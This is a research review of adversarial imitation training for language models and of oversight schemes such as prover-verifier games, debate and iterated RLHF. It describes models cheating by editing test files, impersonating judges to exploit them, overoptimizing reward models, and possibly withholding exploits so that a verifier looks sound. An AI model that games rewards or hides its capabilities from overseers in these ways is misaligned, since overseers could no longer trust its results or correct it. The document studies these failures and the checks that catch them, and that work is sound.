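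In another task, the model could solve an arithmetic puzzle or cheat by editing the test file. When the reward came from the checker alone, more than 96 percent of answers cheated, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. VARL reduced this to 1 percent and raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, although a tenth of the demonstrations also cheated. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. If every policy answer cheated, an ideal discriminator would give cheating a D of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, leaving almost no incentive to cheat. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked much worse on this task. With addition, a cheating answer would earn 1.09, more than any honest attempt that fails.

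On story writing, another language model compared each story with a human one, and VARL's win rate rose from 2 to 22 percent. The discriminator read summaries of plot, style and tone, because one that read the full stories relied heavily on length and made the length of the policy's stories swing widely. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the input further, to a small set of features of each response. Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

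### A discriminator larger than the policy

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, remove the checker again and use D as the only reward. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), has a separate discriminator that sees one answer at a time and never sees the reasoning. It skips updates when the discriminator's recent accuracy exceeds 75 or 90 percent, depending on the task, but forces an update after a long run of skips. The discriminator's size made a large difference:

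| Task and policy size | Copying | RAL, equal sizes | RAL, larger discriminator | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication, 0.6B | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code, 1.7B | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas, 8B | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 |

The figures are percentages, and the puzzle scores include some partial credit. Smaller discriminators levelled off or got worse on the puzzles. This is the reverse of prover-verifier training, where the judge is usually the weaker model.

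A learned reward can outperform a pass-or-fail checker because it gives graded scores. If a policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, all eight of its attempts fail in 66 percent of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups under a pass-or-fail reward. But Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the checker versions, so RAL's lead was not measured at equal training budgets. On chemical formulas, copying outperformed both RAL and the checker versions.

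The discriminator's instructions also indicated what made an answer good, so it did not have to infer this from examples alone. For multiplication, they described the reference answers as exact products, though the discriminator still had to do the arithmetic itself. For the puzzles, they listed the rules of a valid solution and flagged any change to the test file.

RAL's success on the puzzles seems to conflict with VARL's experiments, where a discriminator without a checker barely improved accuracy on the same kind of task. But VARL trained for only about 117 steps, or one pass through 15,000 examples, while RAL's best result took 4,000 steps. RAL also had clean demonstrations.

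The hardest test was writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from only a title. A 32B policy trained against a 235B discriminator, using replay and a slowly updated copy of the discriminator that supplied the reward. Biomedical experts mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55 percent of comparisons, up from 44 percent before training. Five language models did so in 35 percent, up from at most 4 percent. Performance repeatedly dropped and recovered during training. The later abstracts cited preliminary findings, which the policy must have invented because it had only the title. Real abstracts cite such findings, so rewarding the policy for resembling real abstracts encourages it to invent them.

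### Old remedies and new ones

Most of the stabilizers have precedents in robotics:

| Remedy | Language-model methods | Precedent in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Replay for the discriminator | RARO, R-AIRL, VARL, RAL on grant abstracts | Off-policy GAIL |
| Pausing an accurate discriminator | VARL, RAL | The freezing rule in *KlaskTron-IL* |
| Bounded or clipped reward | All four | CREDO, DAIL |
| Restricted input | VARL on stories | Joint positions only, in *TAD* |
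| Tie option and written reasoning | RARO | None |
| Labels or filters based on correctness | R-AIRL, VARL | None |
| Enlarging the discriminator | RAL | The opposite: engineers shrink it |

None of the four methods uses gradient penalties, a standard remedy in robotics. One likely reason is that text consists of discrete tokens, so an answer cannot vary continuously.

The last row of the table points to a real difference between robot control and arithmetic. A robot's movements almost never match the expert's exactly, so a strong discriminator can separate them perfectly and the reward becomes flat. When the task is to multiply two numbers, a correct answer is identical to the expert's, so no discriminator can separate them, and a stronger one is only better at catching wrong answers. Poems and abstracts are more like robot movements, because two good ones are never the same and a strong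 discriminator can always look for some irrelevant difference. This would explain why training was steadier on mathematics than on poetry and grant abstracts, though no experiment isolates the cause.

### Whether stability needs an outside check

RARO and RAL show that the reward does not strictly need a checker, but it has to depend on something outside the policy. *Co-RL* (2026) studies methods in which a model's own answers determine its reward, for example by majority vote. All of them were unstable, and one collapsed late in training as wrong majority answers reinforced themselves. Having two different models supervise each other prevented the collapse and raised the final score on a mathematics test by about 22 points. RARO's policy and critic share all their weights but do not have this problem, presumably because the expert's answers stay fixed.

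Demonstrations constrain adversarial training much more when they determine the right answer, as they do in arithmetic. The most stable results come from such tasks, so there is little evidence that adversarial training is stable without any notion of correctness.

Researchers also use outside checks to choose which model to keep. RARO and R-AIRL select the checkpoint with the best validation score, which for mathematics is measured correctness. Ye and colleagues select by GPT-4o's grades and exclude checkpoints with answers of unacceptable length. Without such a check, a user may not notice a failure. In some R-AIRL runs, for example, the learned reward rose or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50 percent without a lasting gain in correct answers.

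## What the failures mean for oversight schemes

Several proposals for supervising advanced AI use the same two-sided training as adversarial imitation. They are meant for future models whose work people cannot check unaided. An overseer replaces the discriminator, and its judgement becomes the reward. The overseer is still being trained while the other model learns to get a high reward from it.

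Three kinds of scheme have this structure. In a prover-verifier game, a strong prover model writes solutions and a verifier model, usually weaker, learns to tell which are correct. In debate, one model answers a question, another argues against the answer, and a judge decides who wins. The judge's weights often stay fixed, so the opposing debater is the part of the overseer that learns. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on that reward model. The process then repeats with answers from the new policy.

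*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shortens this last cycle. While the policy trains, a language model looks for patterns that exploit the reward model and writes a rule against each one. A judge penalizes later answers that break the current rules.

The failures of adversarial imitation suggest an argument against relying on such schemes:

1. The safety claim describes an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy.
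2. Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.
3. A stable training run may still have settled on a degenerate solution.
4. A finished run is therefore not evidence that the safety claim holds for the models it produced.

### What the equilibrium theorems say

The first claim is accurate for the published theorems. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even when the correct answer is no. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it to answer yes whenever yes is correct, and sound if no prover can convince it to answer yes when the correct answer is no.

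Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on the order of play:

| Order of play | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits to a strategy before the prover and before the question arrives | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, then the question arrives | Complete and sound equilibria exist, but in others the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question arrives | The prover reveals nothing |
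| The question arrives before the verifier commits | The verifier outputs the known answer and learns no way to check |

A prover that commits first has an incentive to send uninformative messages. Suppose half the true answers are yes, and the prover's loss is the negative log of the probability the verifier gives yes. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives yes a probability of 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give yes a probability of 0.99 when it is true and 0.01 when it is false, the average loss rises to 2.31.

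Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the game to mathematics problems with many possible answers in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The prover earns reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The paper proves that a verifier-first equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness if the prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions.

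At such an equilibrium, the sneaky prover always submits the wrong solution that scores highest. If any wrong solution had a positive score, the verifier would lose reward, so a verifier that loses no reward must reject every wrong solution.

This reasoning assumes, as Anil and colleagues state, that some available verifier makes no mistakes. If the verifier must be small, every available one may make mistakes. Reaching an equilibrium would then not be enough, because the game can have one in which the best available verifier accepts some wrong solutions and the sneaky prover supplies them.

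### How close training has to come

The best reply to the first claim is that training need not reach an exact equilibrium if a nearby point is almost as safe. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind and shows how near the point must be.

The protocol addresses a weakness of ordinary debate. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can find the false one. For example, a debater who claims that a large composite number is prime can split the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that a factor exists, but finding it may be infeasible.

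In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. After several rounds, human judgement settles the last subclaim.

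The prover earns reward mainly by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, which leaves the prover little to exploit.

This protection can also defeat honest arguments, so the theorem requires stability. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for a majority vote in which two-thirds of scientific studies agree. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision fixed this.

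Here the prover commits first. If its arguments are stable and it knows the answers to its own subclaims, it answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at every approximate equilibrium. Neither player may be able to gain as much as

ε/ρ^(d+1)

by changing strategy, where d is the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than 95 percent correct answers if the possible gain is below 0.0000024, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. Stability and the prover's knowledge may each fail on only about two inputs in a million. Training might succeed with larger errors, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

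The theorem also does not give a way to find the equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can use standard methods that converge to one. Their proof constructs a good estimator by gradient descent, but they state that this algorithm cannot be run, because each step compares the estimates with the truth, which would take exponential computation. The proof shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but ordinary training would have to find it some other way.

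One proposal is to use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. A low payoff indicates failure, but a high one is ambiguous. The theorem guarantees that for every prover, some estimator keeps the payoff of wrong answers low, but if the trained estimator is worse than that one, a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff.

### Whether training gets there

No general theorem guarantees that training reaches these equilibria. The hardness results for minimax problems concern the worst case, so they do not show that these particular games are hard. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. Anil and colleagues prove convergence only for a toy problem in which the prover sends one of a few symbols.

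One could reply that ordinary deep learning also works without such guarantees, so experiments should decide. The least successful attempt is in *When Debate Fails* (2026), where Guan and Hou trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 percent in the 1-billion-parameter run, and the prover's reward was mostly negative.

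Guan and Hou conclude that the agents converged to degenerate strategies and that the failure was not due to scale alone. However, their 1-billion-parameter prover barely moved from its starting point, so its run shows a lack of learning rather than convergence. They also list small models, limited computation and noisy rewards as limitations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what larger models would do.

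### Training against small verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues had much more success. They used models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, then trained a prover against it. One network played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, with the prompt assigning the role.

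At the start of each round, the prover and verifier returned to their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changed between rounds, since it included solutions from earlier provers. This method combines replay with the cold starts described earlier, so its success provides little evidence about continuous joint training.

The main runs were far from the theorem's sound equilibrium, where the sneaky prover could never find a convincing wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues ended each round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, so every round that ended this way ended with an unsound verifier. The improvement was that later rounds took longer to reach this point.

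To check that the improvement did not come from the shared prover weights, the researchers froze the verifiers and trained separate sneaky provers against them with three different rewards. These attacks also took longer to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

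The relative size of the verifier made a large difference:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, solutions that are hard to check |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar dynamics throughout, with sneaky provers needing more steps in later rounds |
| Equal | Strong provers, but no gain in the verifier's robustness and solutions that are hard to check |

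Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier cannot check the work, while a prover of equal size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They don't rule out badly chosen settings as a cause of the failures. They tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the 1/1,000 verifier, based on whether robustness rose from round to round, then reused that mix for the other sizes. The rise at 1/1,000 is therefore partly a result of selection, and the failures at both extremes may partly reflect a lack of tuning. Nobody knows where a human overseer and a far more capable model would fall on this scale.

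Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the training rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model and more often correct. A prover trained only for correctness was more accurate still, but its solutions became largely unintelligible.

### Rewards that match the theorem and rewards that work

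The theorem requires that any solution fitting the prover's role get a higher reward than any solution that doesn't. The reward that worked best breaks this rule because it gives −1 to every solution that scores below average with the verifier. A correct solution from the helpful prover gets −1 if its score is below average, while a wrong one that scores 0.3 above average gets −0.3.

An alternative reward follows the rule almost exactly. It gives the prover the verifier's score if the solution fits the role and a constant −2 otherwise. This reward led to worse training. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check mathematics.

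A third version dropped the roles and rewarded only the verifier's score, as ordinary RLHF does. The verifiers still became somewhat more robust over the rounds, but in a pilot study, people's ability to judge the solutions did not improve significantly. The theorem's conditions evidently do not predict which reward trains best, so the good results support a tuned procedure more than they support the theorem.

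Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, address the loss of accuracy with two models. A solver is first trained for correctness alone. A translator then rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the same answer. On school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. Their version of the original game reached 22.3 percent, but they note that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap. They show two rounds of training and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

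The separation also introduces a risk, because a faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong. The practical reward penalizes above-average proofs of wrong answers less than below-average ones, which receive −2. This is always true with four proofs per comparison, because no score can be as much as 2 standard deviations above the average. The reward therefore trains the ordinary translator to defend errors, which is safe only if the verifier is sound.

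### Debate with a restrained critic

The most encouraging recent result is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as a fixed judge and never saw the correct answers. In the baseline, the policy's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic that argued against each solution and was rewarded with the remaining share of the votes.

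The baseline soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and nearly all of its solutions eventually contained passages impersonating the judge or the critic. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable. Accuracy with debate peaked at 74.7 percent and held that level for many further steps, compared with peaks of 72.6 percent for the baseline and 77.3 percent for training with an answer checker.

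Slower learning may explain part of the delay in exploiting the judge. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. They also had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. They think that players in debate training will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

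To look for cycling, they had each debater play against slightly older and newer versions of its opponent. Newer versions usually did better early in training, but there was no consistent difference after about 40 percent of the steps. The lack of a difference later in training is mild evidence against cycling. The early advantage of newer versions is ambiguous, because in the game f = xy a player's next version always does better against the current opponent, even though both players are cycling. Matches between widely separated checkpoints would show whether the debaters were improving or cycling.

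### Updating a reward model four times

Iterated RLHF has slower loops, which makes its dynamics easier to see. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, mostly with eight random seeds. They replaced the human raters with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, and used those to train a policy of 410 million parameters. The policy is overoptimized when its score on the small reward model keeps rising while its score on the large one stops improving or falls.

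Overoptimization shrank with each round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. The best results came from training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and resetting the policy to its starting weights each round. Kirchner and colleagues' procedure also keeps old data for training the overseer and restarts the policy each round.

Continuing from the latest policy worked much worse. Once that policy had overoptimized, better reward models did not correct it, and its average score from the large reward model stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Blending the weights of old and new policies helped on average but did not recover the worst runs either. Improving an overseer over time may therefore not correct a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier version of the overseer.

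### Stable runs with useless overseers

The claim that a stable run may be degenerate has the most direct support. The simultaneous version of the prover-verifier game has an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can start a useful exchange alone. When RARO's critic trained without replay, it ended up labeling everything a tie. An overseer can also fail by being too strict, like a learned constraint that forbids whatever the expert did not do. A verifier that rejected every unfamiliar solution would block all new ideas along with all attacks.

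Anil and colleagues warn that even high verifier accuracy during training is a poor measure of success, because the verifier may be recognizing quirks of one prover's messages. They demonstrated the problem with small images, in which the verifier could see only the part that the prover pointed to. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim once a new prover learned to deceive it. The verifier trained in the adversarial game rejected practically all of them. (Their tables call this measure precision, but the numbers fit only specificity, the share of false claims rejected.)

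The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise warns that updating a reward model together with the policy does not help if the two settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

Degenerate solutions can be easy to find with the right measurements. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, falling accuracy revealed the failure at once, while the reward curve alone would have looked like steady progress. But they could measure accuracy only because the problems had known answers.

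### How much a finished run shows

A finished run is some evidence that the verifier is sound, so the conclusion as stated is too strong. The strength of that evidence depends on whether bad runs look different from good ones. Suppose a developer initially gives training a 70 percent chance of producing a sound verifier, and expects 90 percent of sound runs and 60 percent of unsound ones to look stable. A stable run raises the estimate only to 78 percent. If the verifier then survives an attack that 90 percent of sound verifiers and 10 percent of unsound ones would survive, the estimate rises to 97 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a test designed to expose failure gives stronger evidence than a smooth training curve.

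The argument also does not rule out the weaker safety claim that a scheme can make an overseer harder to fool without reaching an equilibrium. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters against each other raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single persuader without an opponent brought no such gain. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that when reward models were first trained on adversarial examples, the policies trained with them drifted less from their starting point and gave answers that another language model preferred.

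These improvements were measured against a particular set of attacks. They support using such training as one layer of protection, but they don't show that a trained overseer will reject every harmful output a stronger model could find.

### Where the labels come from

One advantage of oversight games over imitation is that the verifier has a fixed target. A wrong solution stays wrong however good the prover becomes, so the verifier is still useful at the end of training, whereas an ideal discriminator becomes uninformative as the learner improves. Evidence of instability in GAIL therefore does not transfer directly to these games.

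This advantage depends on someone knowing which solutions are right. Kirchner and colleagues used correct answers to train both players, and they expect the method to be less relevant where such answers are too hard or expensive to obtain. Kim and Lee also gave the correct answer to their sneaky translator. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the large reward model was right by definition and no policy could mislead it, whereas human raters can be mistaken or misled.

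Debate needs fewer labels. Kenton and colleagues used none in the main training, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues need human judgement only for the last subclaim. Without labels, however, the judge's errors affect the rewards. When Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned only slowly, although separate training had shown that it could learn to recognize correct solutions. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. They expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions of value or taste.

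A verifier might learn on problems with known answers and then oversee problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it, since they trained on a single kind of problem. It would be hard to confirm that the verifier works on the new problems, because their answers are not known.

### Models that reason about their own training

The equilibrium theorems assume that each player tries only to maximize its payoff in the game. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions in training will shape future models. This reasoning doesn't necessarily change what a model does. But a prover that acted on it could give up reward in one round to influence what later training produces, and the theorems don't cover such a player.

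Kirchner and colleagues measure robustness by counting the steps until a sneaky prover finds an exploit. If the prover could produce an exploit but withheld it, the count would rise and the verifier would look more robust than it is. The verifier would also never train on the withheld exploit.

The strongest counterargument is that reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward, so it should train away a habit of holding back. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for this when they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction and brought peak accuracy to about the normal level. However, an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned, and they leave learned misalignment to future work. A model could reliably hold back an exploit only if it rarely tried it during training, since a few rewarded attempts would teach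 it to try again.

### Checks an overseer could run

The most informative check is to freeze the player that commits first and train a new opponent against it. In a prover-verifier game, this means freezing the verifier and training new sneaky provers, preferably with more computation than the original provers had. In prover-estimator debate, it means freezing the prover and training a new estimator. If the prover's payoff drops against the new estimator, the old one was too weak for the original payoff to count as evidence. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to search for weaknesses in a frozen reward model. A policy that had learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, so an attack in one domain may reveal problems in another.

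New opponents should come from different model families, in case one model fails to find an exploit or does not use one it finds. Anil and colleagues also optimized the messages to the verifier directly, without a prover. This search does not depend on a prover's behavior, but it is harder with text than with the lists of numbers they used. A failed attack shows only that exploits are difficult to find with a given method and budget, not that the verifier is sound.

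Overseers should also keep some labelled problems out of training and the choice of settings and checkpoints. The new opponents should try to get the verifier to accept wrong solutions to these problems, since ordinary wrong answers are easier to reject. If the verifier accepts none of 300 independent wrong solutions, overseers can be 95 percent confident that it accepts fewer than 1 percent of such solutions. That figure applies only to similar problems and attacks. Labels for a few difficult tasks, such as long research projects that experts have checked at great expense, would be worth more than many labels for easy ones.

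Developers also need to repeat whole training runs, because testing a trained model on thousands of problems doesn't measure how often training fails. It takes 59 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of runs fail, and few developers could afford that many for a large model. They could repeat most of the runs with smaller models, but the prover-verifier results show that changing the relative size of the two players can change the outcome.

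The judge also needs to be checked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and it tests panels that differ in size, diversity and voting rule. A developer could keep one judge out of training and compare its verdicts with those of the judge that supplies the reward. If the verdicts agree at first and later diverge, the policy may be exploiting the training judge. Agreement is less informative, because two judges built from similar models may make the same mistakes.
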